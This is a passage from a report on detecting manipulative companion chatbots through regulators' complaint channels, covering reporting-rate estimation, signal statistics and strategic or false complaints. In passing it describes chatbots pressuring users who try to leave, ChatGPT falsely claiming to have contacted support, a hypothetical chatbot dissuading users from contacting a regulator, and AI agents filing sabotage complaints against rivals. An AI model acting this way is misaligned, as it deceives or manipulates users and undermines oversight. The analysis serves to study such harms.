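It would be easy to calculate a reporting rate if someone knew how many harms had occurred. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to do without this for problems that residents report to a city, such as fallen trees. When a neighbourhood sends few reports, either few trees have fallen or the residents seldom report them. Liu and colleagues prove that a list of reported incidents cannot separate the two explanations if it omits repeat reports. With the repeats, it can:

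1. Treat the first report of a fallen tree as proof that the incident exists, and start a clock at that moment. Leave the first report itself out of the count, because the data contain only trees that somebody reported.
2. Stop the clock when the city inspects the tree or works on it, or after a fixed limit if that comes sooner. The limit was 100 days in the main analysis.
3. Count the further reports that arrive while the clock is running, leaving out repeats by the same caller.
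4. Add up these further reports for all similar incidents and divide by the total time on the clocks. The result is the reporting rate per day, and one divided by it is the average delay before a first report.

In a made-up example, the clocks for three trees run for 10, 20 and 30 days, and one, zero and two further reports arrive. That is three reports in 60 days, or 0.05 a day, so the first report of a tree of this kind takes 20 days on average. If crews cleared every such tree after 30 days, the same model implies that about 22% (e to the power of −0.05 × 30) would never be reported.

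The calculation assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate. Liu and colleagues let the rate vary with the type of problem, the risk and the neighbourhood. They applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York street trees and about 950,000 requests in Chicago. Manhattan residents took an estimated 2.2 days to report a hazardous tree in poor condition, and Queens residents took 4.3 days. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, the estimated delays were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Across smaller areas, the reporting rate differed by a factor of three.

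Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, allowed them to check these estimates because they knew roughly when the trees had come down. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For single incidents it was only 0.20, as one would expect, since who walks past a tree, and when, is a matter of chance. A weakness is that most incidents never got a second report. The fitted model assigned about two thirds of them to a class that cannot get one, so the estimates depend mostly on the remaining third, although a version without this class gave similar results.

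The method suits events that several strangers can see. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily handle private incidents such as bed bugs in a flat, and a conversation with a companion chatbot is just as private. It might still work for a change that affects many users at once, such as a bad model update, if staff treated the update as the incident and each user's complaint as a repeat report. But the reports would have to be independent. After the GPT-4o update, users read one another's posts on X, so a rate estimated from their complaints would have been too high.

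### What a share of complaints implies about risk

A regulator that cannot measure reporting rates can still ask how much they would have to differ between groups to explain the complaint counts it sees. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) worked this out for groups of people who use the same system. The paper predates the proposal for aggregated individual reporting and shares three authors with it.

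A group's over-representation is its share of complaints divided by its share of users. Chatbot K has 24% of the complaints and 10% of the users, so its over-representation is 2.4. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the group's complaint rate divided by the overall complaint rate. K's rate is 240 complaints from 1 million users, or 0.024%, and the overall rate is 1,000 from 10 million, or 0.01%, which again gives 2.4.

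Each of these rates is a harm rate multiplied by the number of reports per harm. Dividing one by the other gives

over-representation = relative risk × (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm),

where relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the average harm rate. Now suppose that the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the average. The bracket is then no larger than b, so

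relative risk ≥ over-representation ÷ b.

In the paper's example, no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, and a test finds a group whose share of reports is at least 1.75 times its base share. That group's relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

For K, the regulator might assume that b is 1.5. K's relative risk is then at least 2.4 ÷ 1.5 = 1.6. The answer depends heavily on that assumption:

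| Largest plausible b for Chatbot K | Smallest relative risk consistent with the reports |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (K's users report like everyone else) | 2.4 |
| 1.25 | 1.92 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 0.8 |

If b is 2.4 or higher, the reports no longer show that K is worse than average. This break-even value always equals the over-representation, so a sceptic would have to argue that K's users file at least 2.4 times as many reports per harm as everybody else. Reports by people whom K never harmed also count towards b, because "reports per harm" includes every report. The calculation treats 24% as exact, but a real channel has to allow for chance. Dai and colleagues do this with a statistical test that they update with each new report.

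To see how large b can get, Dai and colleagues simulated complaints using real mortgage data that showed whom lenders had rejected despite healthy finances. When applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain, the group with the most reports per harm had 1.4 times the average. The figure was 2.3 when every rejected applicant complained, and 2.7 when those with the worst finances complained most, which they consider unlikely.

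Treating each chatbot as a group adapts the paper by Dai and colleagues, whose main examples are demographic groups using one system. The paper also allows other groups, such as the patients who received a particular batch of a medicine. Patients rarely know or care which batch they got, so one batch's patients have little reason to report more readily than another's. Chatbot users know which chatbot they are talking to, and chatbots attract different people, so their reporting rates may differ more. In Raval's nine cases, complaints per victim differed by a factor of about 20 even among the five cases with small losses. Five companion chatbots that share a form and a type of harm should differ less than that, but 1.5 is an assumption that the regulator has to defend, and the regulator would be wise to publish the break-even value next to it.

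### From relative risk to the rate of harm

A relative risk of 1.6 does not tell the regulator whether K harms one user in a million or one in ten. For that, Dai and colleagues give another formula. Let T be how often the group's harmed members report and F how often its unharmed members report, both as multiples of the average reporting rate among all users. If H is the share of the group that suffers harm, then

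over-representation = T × H + F × (1 − H),

and solving for H gives

H = (over-representation − F) ÷ (T − F),

provided that harmed members report more often than unharmed ones. In the paper's example, a group has 1.5 times its base share of reports, its unharmed members report at the average rate (F = 1) and its harmed members at twice that rate (T = 2). The harm rate is then 0.5 ÷ 1 = 50%, which would be alarming for any product.

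A T of 2 is very low for most products, though. In the invented example, only one user in 10,000 reports anything. If 5% of harmed K users complain and nobody else does, T is 500, F is 0, and the harm rate is 2.4 ÷ 500, or about 0.5%. If one harmed user in a thousand complains instead, T is 10 and the harm rate is 24%. These rates give the 4,800 and 240,000 harmed users from the beginning, and the regulator can't tell from the reports which is right. It would need a survey of users, like the FTC's fraud surveys, to estimate T.

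The paper also contains a mistake that could mislead someone who applies it. Dai and colleagues write that if all groups report alike and nobody reports falsely, the harm rates of a flagged group and some other group must differ by at least the over-representation minus one. For a group with twice its base share of reports, this would mean that every member suffered harm and nobody in the other group did. Their formula divides the over-representation minus one by T, so the guaranteed gap is far smaller when harm is rare.

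### Complaints that follow publicity

Stimulated reporting is a rise in complaints that comes from publicity, without any rise in harm. In one well-documented case, Procter & Gamble introduced Pampers Dry Max nappies quietly in 2009 and launched them more widely in March 2010, according to the trade magazine Nonwovens Industry. Parents blamed the nappies for rashes and burns. A Facebook group that wanted the old version back grew nearly sevenfold, to 7,150 members, in less than a month.

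The US Consumer Product Safety Commission received nearly 4,700 reports of nappy rash from April to August 2010. Nearly 85% of them came in May, and then the number dropped sharply. The Star Tribune linked the spike to wide publicity for the parents' online protest. *Pampers VP Denies Rash Claims* (Nonwovens Industry, 2010) reports that Pampers attributed the rumours to a small number of parents, some of whom missed the old product while others favoured rival brands or cloth nappies.

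The CPSC and Health Canada examined the nappy's materials, construction and how it retained heat and moisture. Staff also reviewed medical literature and a skin-patch study by Procter & Gamble. They found no specific cause that linked Dry Max to the rashes, though they could not rule out a problem for some sensitive babies.

Most babies get nappy rash at some point, so at any moment many parents have a rash to explain, and they found an explanation in the news. The drop after May fits this account, but it would also fit a faulty product that worried parents had stopped buying, so the technical review mattered more than the curve. Companion chatbots are a close parallel, because loneliness, insomnia and family quarrels are common among people who have never used one. After a widely shared story about Chatbot K, many of its users could sincerely blame it for such troubles. Publicity about companion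 chatbots in general would raise reports about all five products and might leave K's share unchanged, but a story about K alone would raise b for K.

Complaints about sudden acceleration in Toyota cars followed a similar course, with a different result. In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, accelerated out of control and crashed near San Diego, killing four people. Toyota then recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and, from January 2010, because some pedals could stick. Complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, rose sharply after the crash and the recalls, and again around the congressional hearings of early 2010. Many people suspected that the electronic throttle was at fault.

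NHTSA asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause of the dangerous accelerations in Toyota cars. In February 2011 the two agencies reported that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing them, although NASA cautioned that this did not prove such a fault impossible. NHTSA attributed the timing and volume of the complaints mainly to publicity. But the trapped and sticking pedals were real defects, and in 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation and admitted that it had misled the public about them. A regulator that had dismissed the whole surge in complaints as the result of publicity would have missed these defects.

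## Setting an alarm on incoming complaints

A regulator cannot investigate every surge in complaints, but the Toyota case shows that dismissing one can be dangerous. The regulator therefore needs an alarm, which is a rule set in advance for when complaints about a product justify an investigation, even though they do not establish wrongdoing.

Two kinds of alarm suit a complaint channel. The proportional reporting ratio, which drug regulators have used for decades, flags products that draw an unusual kind of complaint. Dai and colleagues propose a sequential test that flags products that draw more than their share of all complaints, and staff can check it after every report.

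### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a drug or how many of those harmed report it. The proportional reporting ratio needs neither number because it compares reports only with other reports. Evans, Waller and Davis developed it in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001), using the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions.

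In the invented example, suppose staff file a report under "pressure to leave" only when the chatbot threatened a departing user or refused to let them go, and not for mere sulking. They then sort all 1,000 reports into a 2-by-2 table:

| | Pressure on people who try to leave | All other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot K | a = 60 | b = 180 | 240 |
| The other four chatbots | c = 38 | d = 722 | 760 |

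The formula is

ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)].

Pressure makes up 25% of the reports about K and 5% of the reports about the others, so the ratio is 5.

The usual screening rule has three conditions: at least three reports of the kind in question, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far a table departs from what one would expect if product and complaint were unrelated, and chance alone pushes it past 4 in about one table in 22. With n for the total number of reports, a common version is

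n × (|ad − bc| − n ÷ 2)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

For K, it is about 80. A study in the European Medicines Agency (EMA) catalogue used a different rule, which requires three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. K's interval runs from 3.4 to 7.3, so K meets that rule too.

Evans and colleagues tried their rule on 15 newly marketed drugs with the highest levels of reporting. It produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating, and 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. A regulator of chatbots should expect a different mix. It has no list of known side effects to set aside, and complaints about a companion app can come from the loneliness that led people to use it, much as some drug signals came from the underlying disease.

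Drug-safety researchers still use the rule, sometimes with an addition. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false signals when an analyst tests many pairs of drug and side effect. Even a small complaint channel involves many tests, since five chatbots and a dozen complaint categories make 60 tables.

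### What the ratio can miss

The ratio compares the mix of complaints, so if K drew ten times as many complaints of every kind, its ratio would still be 5. A chatbot that manipulated its users in every way at once could therefore look normal. When the regulator knows how many users each chatbot has, it should compare complaints per user. K drew 60 reports of pressure per million users, and the other four chatbots drew about 4 per million, a gap of 14 to 1.

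A second bad product can also hide the first, an effect that drug-safety analysts call masking. Suppose a rival, Chatbot L, accounted for 200 of the other 760 reports, and 150 of those were about pressure. If the remaining chatbots stayed at 5%, pressure would make up 23% of the reports about K's rivals, and K's ratio would fall from 5 to about 1.1. L would trip the alarm but K would not. The simple remedy is to remove each flagged product from the comparison group and recalculate the ratios.

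Small counts cause the opposite problem. Suppose a chatbot has ten reports, three of them in a category that makes up 3% of reports overall. The expected number is 0.3, so the observed number is ten times too high, and three reports are enough to produce a signal. Bayesian versions start from the assumption that the product is ordinary and move away from it only as reports accumulate. A common simple form adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers, which lowers the small chatbot's score from 10 to 3.5 ÷ 0.8, or 4.4. For K, with 60 reports of pressure against an expected 23.5, the score barely changes, from 2.55 to 2.52.

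The two best-known Bayesian versions are the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker and the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network. The FDA uses the Gamma Poisson method on VAERS and checks whether the EB05, a cautious low estimate of the shrunken ratio, is above 2. An internal email from January 2021 reported that the weekly run had found no EB05 above 2 for any Covid vaccine. According to the accompanying slides, such a statistical signal is not a safety signal.

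A threshold that suits one score does not suit another. For heart inflammation after the second dose of an mRNA Covid vaccine, *Myocarditis and Pericarditis Post-mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination* gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3.61 and a Bayesian score of 0.38. The Bayesian score is a base-2 logarithm, so it corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.3. The gap probably arises because the Bayesian score compares the vaccine with all reports, including its own, which made up much of the total. Shrinkage can hardly explain it, because there were thousands of reports. Including K's own complaints in the comparison also lowers its score, from 5 against its rivals to 2.55 against the whole channel.

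### Why constant checking needs a higher threshold

Staff who watch a channel will want to recalculate every week or whenever a report comes in. But *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that the usual confidence intervals hold only for a sample size chosen beforehand. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. An analyst who checks accumulating data ten times with an ordinary 5% test will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time, and one who never stops checking is certain to raise one eventually.

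Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the channel. For each product, they test the hypothesis that its true share of reports is at most β times its base share, where the administrator chooses β. K's base share is 10%, so if β is 1.5, the hypothesis is that K's true share is at most 15%. The alarm goes off when the reports provide strong enough evidence against the hypothesis.

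In the simpler version, staff count the reports about K. After t reports to the channel, the alarm threshold is

t × β × base share + ½ × √( 2.07 × t × ln( m × (2 + log₂ t)² ÷ α ) ),

where m is the number of products and α is the error level. The first term is the number of reports one would expect if K sat exactly at the limit. The rest is a margin for luck. It grows roughly with the square root of t, so it becomes less important as reports accumulate. The part with log₂ t pays for the constant checking.

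The number of products appears because the regulator is running five tests at once, each with its own chance of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error level by the number of tests, so each chatbot is tested at the 1% level.

At 1,000 reports, with a factor of 1.5, five products and an error level of 0.05, the calculation for K runs as follows:

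1. The expected count at the limit is 1,000 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 150.
2. The logarithm of 1,000 to base 2 is 9.97. Adding 2 and squaring gives about 143.
3. Multiplying by 5 and dividing by 0.05 gives about 14,300, whose natural logarithm is 9.57.
4. The margin is ½ × √(2.07 × 1,000 × 9.57), or about 70.
5. The threshold is 150 + 70 = 220.

K's 240 reports are enough to raise an alarm. If its share had been a steady 24% from the start, the alarm would have gone off after about 600 total reports, in the eighth week of the quarter. A regulator that had promised to look only once, at exactly 1,000 reports, could have used a threshold of about 176, which is 44 reports lower than the threshold that allows looking at any time.

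Correcting for several products raises the threshold much less. The threshold would be 214 if K were the only product and 231 with 115 products, because it depends on the number of products only through a logarithm.

The margin of 70 is the same for every product, so small products must exceed their base share by a larger factor to raise an alarm. A chatbot with 1% of the users would need 86 reports out of 1,000, more than eight times its base share. Dai and colleagues also give an approximate version that replaces the ½ with a figure suited to the product's size. This lowers K's threshold to about 200 and the small chatbot's to about 32. The approximate version's guarantee holds only for large numbers of reports, so they require a minimum number before it can raise an alarm.

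### The betting-style version

Dai and colleagues' other test can be understood as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will be about K. The gambler also chooses how much to risk, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.7, a report about K multiplies the money by 1 + 0.7 × 0.85, or 1.595, and a report about any other chatbot multiplies it by 1 − 0.7 × 0.15, or 0.895. The odds are fair if K's true share is exactly 15%, because gains and losses then cancel out on average. If K's share is lower, the gambler tends to lose.

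A gambler who gets rich at this game is therefore evidence that K's share is above 15%. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, makes this exact: the chance that the money ever reaches $100, at any point in an endless game, is at most 1 in 100. With five products and an error level of 0.05, $100 is the threshold for each product, and it stays the same however many reports arrive. (In the paper the test tracks the logarithm of the money, so the threshold is ln 100, about 4.6.)

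If K's share held at 24%, a gambler who happened to choose 0.7 at the start would reach $100 after about 166 reports, while the count would take about 600. The actual method starts without betting and adjusts its stake after every report, so it would take longer than 166 reports. It is still usually faster than the finite-sample count and has the same strict guarantee.

### The test on vaccine reports

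Dai and colleagues replayed the VAERS reports of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination in the order they arrived. They divided patients into 29 groups by age and sex, set the error level at 0.1 and began with a factor of 2, which assumes that no group files false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. For each test, the table gives the date in 2021 when it would have flagged the two groups of young men, and the total number of myocarditis reports received from all groups by then.

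| Version of the test | Men aged 18 to 29 | Males aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Betting-style, factor 2 | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Finite-sample count, factor 2 | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Approximate count, factor 2 | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Betting-style, factor 3 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

The younger group came later partly because the United States authorised a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 only on 10 May.

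To see how much the results depended on the order of arrival, they also shuffled the reports 100 times. Within the first 100 reports, the approximate count had flagged a group in every shuffle, the betting-style test in about 80 and the finite-sample count in about 20.

Dai and colleagues knew to look for myocarditis, but that choice relied on hindsight less than it may seem. CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Standard Operating Procedures for COVID-19* (2021), dated 29 January, already listed myopericarditis among the events that staff should watch, because Covid itself can cause it. The base shares are more open to objection. The government published vaccination rates by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so Dai and colleagues multiplied one by the other. If young men were less likely to get vaccinated than young women, their true base share was smaller, and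 the test would have flagged them even sooner.

The ratio at the moment of an alarm tends to overstate the problem, because alarms are more likely to go off when chance adds to the real harm. South Korea ran monthly sequential tests for myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, using the number of days people had been at risk, which complaint channels never have. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* reports six alarms for mRNA vaccines in people under 40. In five of them, the relative risk was higher at the alarm than in the full data. For the third dose at ages 18 to 39, it was 5.2 at the alarm and 2.6 in the full data.

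### Choosing the factor and the error level

The factor affects the threshold far more than the error level does. For K at 1,000 reports, tightening the error level from 10% to 1% raises the threshold from 218 to 226. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 raises it from 220 to 270, and K no longer sets off the alarm.

Dai and colleagues suggest that the administrator set the factor by deciding what relative risk of harm would be unacceptable and multiplying it by b, the highest plausible ratio of one product's reports per harm to the average. For a relative risk of 1.2 and a b of 1.25, the factor is 1.5.

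A higher factor requires more reports, though. In their mortgage data, with 115 groups and a complaint from every rejected applicant, the betting-style test needed an average of 519 reports to raise its first alarm at a factor of 1.2. It needed 1,073 at 1.4, 2,714 at 1.6 and 9,977 at 1.8. Dai and colleagues recommend starting low and testing again at higher factors if the alarm goes off quickly. Reusing the same reports for these tests is statistically valid and shows how strong the evidence is.

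K's count stays above the threshold up to a factor of about 1.69. With b at 1.5, the reports support a relative risk of at least 1.13. The regulator should use this figure rather than 1.6, which treats K's 24% share as exact.

An error level of 5% over the life of the channel seems reasonable when an alarm leads only to an investigation. The test then has at most a 5% chance of ever flagging a product whose share of reports is within the limit. This is not the chance that a given alarm is wrong, which also depends on how common manipulative products are.

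### Where user numbers could come from

Unlike the proportional reporting ratio, the sequential test needs base shares, and few AI companies publish comparable figures. The best source is figures that companies are legally required to report to the regulator. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, but a companion app may not count as either. Download figures include people who installed an app and never opened it again. A survey is independent of the companies but imprecise for small products. In a country of 60 million where K has 1 million users, a survey of 2,000 people would find about 33 of them, give or take 11.

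That is not good enough here. If K had 1.15 million users instead of 1 million, and the other chatbots still had 9 million, its base share would rise to 11.3% and its 240 reports would fall just short of the threshold. K's company could therefore avoid setting off the alarm by exaggerating its user numbers by 15%, and companies tend to exaggerate these numbers anyway. The regulator should define "user" itself, ask every company for the same measure and check the answers against a second source.

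User numbers also change during a quarter. Dai and colleagues regard changing base shares as fairly easy to handle, since each new report can be compared with that day's base share. The difficulty is getting user numbers often enough.

### When reports are not independent

Dai and colleagues' model treats each report as a separate draw, but the mathematics requires only that, as long as K is within the limit, the chance that the next report concerns K never exceeds 15%, whatever has arrived before. A news story about K or a campaign of forged reports can break this condition for weeks without any change in the chatbot. The 100 identical reports about K are a worry because the formula counts them as 100 separate pieces of evidence even if one person sent them all.

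Such a guarantee can fail badly, as a study of forecasting models shows. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) used a monitor that also relies on Ville's inequality to track the models' errors. At a 5% error level, false alarms would be expected in at most about 7 of 135 runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in all 135. The program was not at fault, since it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data without any dependence. Other detectors of the same family failed in the same way. The forecasting data were an extreme case, because consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values, and complaints are rarely that dependent on one another. But the operator of a complaint channel cannot know in advance how dependent its reports will be.

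Han and Qu recommend testing the whole system on clean data and publishing the raw number of alarms. A regulator could replay its rule on old complaints about products that it has investigated and cleared. If the alarm goes off in far more than 5% of the replays, the 5% false-alarm rate does not hold for that channel, and the regulator has to raise the factor or the threshold.

They also found that a monitor can disturb the system it monitors. When a monitor's alarms changed the forecasting system whose errors it tracked, it raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data in which nothing had changed. Complaint channels have a similar feedback loop, because news of an alarm about K will prompt more people to complain about K. The regulator should close the count on the day it announces an alarm and keep later reports in a separate series.

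## Who files false or slanted complaints, and what they gain

The sequential test limits false alarms that arise by chance, but it does not protect against people who try to trigger or prevent an alarm.

A strategic report is a complaint that someone files, shapes, withholds or blocks for a gain other than getting the described harm noticed or put right. It may be true, as when a man who lost his savings on a chatbot's advice reports it only to help his lawsuit. A woman who sincerely but wrongly blames a chatbot for her insomnia has not filed a strategic report. A sabotage report is a false or misleading complaint meant to damage the product it names.

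| Who | What they stand to gain | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor | Customers who leave the accused product | Too many complaints about the rival |
| A person who is suing, or their law firm | Evidence, new clients, pressure for a settlement | Too many complaints about the product in the lawsuit, often with a real injury behind them |
| Organised users | The survival of a product they like, or the end of one they oppose | Sudden bursts, for or against a product |
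| The accused company | No alarm and a cleaner public record | Too few complaints about its own product, or too many about its rivals |
| An AI agent that competes with other agents | The removal of a rival | Too many complaints about the rival |

Some people who file complaints have money at stake even though they don't own the product and haven't been harmed. Credit repair firms file complaints for paying customers, and an investor who had bet against Tesla's shares once petitioned the US car safety regulator to investigate the company.

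### Competitors

The best evidence of sabotage comes from online reviews, where economists have estimated the number of fakes without identifying individual ones. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) relies on a difference between two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had used the site to book at least one night at the hotel in the previous six months. A fake review on Expedia therefore cost the price of a room and left a credit card trail.

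"Promotional Reviews: An Empirical Investigation of Online Review Manipulation" uses reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized US cities, collected in October 2011, to compare each hotel's share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia. A bad hotel should do badly on both sites. If the gap between the sites is wider for hotels with a competitor within half a kilometre, the competitors are probably writing some of the bad reviews.

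Mayzlin and colleagues estimated that a hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews on TripAdvisor than an isolated hotel did. The average hotel had 120 reviews there, 30 of them negative, so six fakes would be about a fifth of its bad reviews. The estimate assumes that TripAdvisor's users don't dislike hotels with such neighbours for some reason that Expedia's users don't share. The researchers controlled for many hotel characteristics, which makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it.

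Small owners cheat more, they argue, because a fake review benefits one hotel, while the penalty can fall on every hotel the owner has. After an executive of the Clare Inn in Ireland solicited favourable reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the group. By the same reasoning, a start-up whose only product is a companion chatbot has more to gain from sabotage, and less to lose, than a company with dozens of products.

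Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, whose software had filtered out about 16% of them as suspicious. Restaurants that faced more competition received more unfavourable fakes, and chains were less likely to cheat, as with the hotels. The 16% includes restaurants praising themselves as well as sabotage, and it counts only what the software suspected. Data from a Yelp sting that caught businesses soliciting fake reviews supported the main results.

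A false copyright claim can do more damage than a bad review, because a search engine will often remove the page almost automatically and consider the owner's objection only later. In November 2023, Google sued two people, alleging that they had used at least 65 accounts to send false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses in order to push competing websites out of its search results.

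There is almost no direct evidence that companies sabotage rivals through official complaint databases, and nobody seems to have documented a company filing forged complaints about one with the CFPB, VAERS or a similar body. The closest of the cases so far is Pampers' statement that some of the parents behind the nappy-rash rumours favoured rival brands, but Pampers was the company the rumours accused.

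Competitors may rarely file false complaints with regulators because they usually gain little from it. One more entry in a database neither removes the product from sale nor appears where customers buy it. It's also riskier than posting a fake review, because lying to a US federal agency is a crime, and the CFPB forwards each complaint to the company, which can reply that it has no such customer. Alternatively, sabotage may happen without anyone finding it, because there is rarely a source of verified customer reports, like Expedia's hotel reviews, to compare an official database with. Crude fakes can get in. James Laidler once reported to VAERS that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the system accepted the report. Staff later asked for his permission to delete it, and without his consent it would have stayed.

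If a regulator sets up a public alarm for AI products, and 200 complaints can start an investigation that makes the news, people have more to gain from forging a complaint than they ever did at the CFPB. The clean record of existing databases is therefore weak evidence that a new one would have few forged complaints.

### People who are suing, and their lawyers

The effect of lawsuits on complaint databases is much better documented. Goodman and Nordin (2006), in *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source*, searched VAERS records for words such as "lawyer" and "attorney" to find reports related to lawsuits. At the time, many US families were suing over thimerosal, a mercury-based vaccine preservative they blamed for their children's autism.

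Orac (2008) gives the detailed figures in the blog post *How vaccine litigation distorts the VAERS database*. Orac is the pen name of the surgeon David Gorski, who has no sympathy for the lawsuits. Excluding reports about the Lyme disease vaccine, litigation accounted for 7 reports in 2000 and 213 in 2002. It accounted for none of the autism reports in 1999 and 35% in 2002. Among reports that mentioned thimerosal for reasons other than an allergic reaction, the litigation share rose from zero in 2000 to 87% in 2002.

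These are probably underestimates. VAERS staff told Goodman and Nordin that the word search had missed some cases from the government's vaccine compensation programme. It would also have missed any report that a family filed on a lawyer's advice without mentioning the lawyer.

Litigants used published analyses of VAERS data as evidence that vaccines cause autism, while the lawsuits were adding autism reports to VAERS, so the argument was partly circular. Most of these reports were presumably not lies, since the children did have autism, but the implied cause was false. A form that asks only what happened and when cannot be used to detect that error.

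Lawyers still file many such complaints. The FDA's database of suspected drug side effects records the occupation of whoever filed each report. According to *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium*, lawyers filed 49.2% of the reports about that drug, which treats bladder pain, and consumers filed 30.1%.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, show how litigation can inflate a statistical signal. They searched 20.7 million reports for drugs associated with osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that is the subject of mass litigation in the United States, had a reporting odds ratio of 157.9. This measure resembles the proportional reporting ratio but compares odds instead of shares. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of the cases. When Qi and colleagues kept only the reports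 from health professionals, the ratio fell to 6.3.

The lawsuits seem to have multiplied tenofovir's bone signal by about 25. A regulator who saw only the higher number would think it one of the most dangerous drugs for bones ever sold. But the lower number, 6.3, is still a strong signal, so dismissing it entirely as lawyers' work would also be wrong, or at least hasty. Canada's database gave 6.2 and Japan's 10.5, and Qi and colleagues describe both as less affected by solicited reports.

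The lawsuits also helped hide signals for other drugs. When Qi and colleagues removed the drugs that dominated the osteonecrosis reports, including the HIV drugs in litigation, the estimates for the remaining drugs rose about 2.35-fold. Chatbot L masked Chatbot K in the same way.

Parents are already suing over companion chatbots, so a regulator should expect law firms to file complaints regularly. Qi and colleagues could compare other reports of drug side effects with doctors' reports in the same database, because doctors report side effects as part of their work. A regulator would lack that check, since few therapists or doctors would think of reporting a chatbot.

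### Organised users

Users who want to keep a product can find one another easily because they gather on the same forums, while people the product has harmed are mostly alone. When users protested the loss of GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. A mother in Utah who tried to tell the company about her son's delusions could not find a phone number to call.

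These protesters openly asked for the return of something they valued and were apparently sincere, so their posts were not strategic reports. A regulator would face a harder problem if it persuaded Chatbot K's company to stop the chatbot from pleading when users leave. K's most devoted users may then file hundreds of complaints that the new version is cold and has damaged their mental health. Some would mean it, and others would write whatever they thought would bring the old version back. The second group's complaints would be strategic, but they would read the same as the sincere ones.

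The same applies to campaigns against a product. About 75% of the autism reports VAERS received between 1990 and 2001 came after a 1998 study, since retracted, claimed a link between autism and the MMR vaccine. Most of the parents who filed them presumably believed what they wrote. Their reports followed publicity, as with the nappy rashes, and it would have been unfair to treat the parents as saboteurs.

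Organised campaigns are small compared with everyday complaints, but concentrated in time. The grieving posts that Rowe and colleagues found made up about 1.5% of the posts about AI harm they studied, but each of the two peaks would have looked like a crisis in weekly monitoring.

### Accused companies

The companies that people complain about have the strongest motive to change the number of complaints, and they often have the means. Some had contracts that forbade customers to post critical reviews, until the US Congress voided such clauses in 2016. In 2022, the clothing retailer Fashion Nova paid $4.2 million to settle FTC allegations that it had automatically published four- and five-star reviews while holding back hundreds of thousands of lower-rated ones.

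An AI company has an unusual advantage in preventing complaints, because unhappy users often complain to its product first. For example, ChatGPT falsely claimed to have contacted human support staff, which left a user believing that a complaint was in progress when none existed, though nothing suggests that OpenAI intended this. A companion chatbot that pleads with users who say goodbye could also plead with users who mention a regulator, but there is no evidence yet that any does.

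Companies can also relabel complaints after they arrive. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as suspected fraud, which kept these complaints out of the public database. That was 8% of all the complaints the agency sent out. They returned another 63,200 because an unauthorised third party was involved, and about 4,000 because of a lawsuit. They marked a further 302,200 as duplicates.

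One credit bureau returned over 420,000 complaints for suspected fraud, more than 90% of all such returns. Many of its suspicions may be correct. The CFPB says that credit repair firms and others are misusing the complaint process, and 88% of all complaints in 2025 concerned credit reporting. But the three large US credit bureaus should attract much the same kind of abuse, and all other companies together, including the other two bureaus, made fewer than 47,000 such returns. Fraudsters may prefer one bureau, but it is more likely that this bureau applies the label much more freely than the others do.

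A comparison of the three bureaus based on the public database would therefore reflect their labelling habits as well as their conduct. It is hard to say which bureau's figures are closer to the truth, because a bureau that returns no complaints as fraudulent may be leaving forged ones in its figures.

### AI agents that can report their rivals

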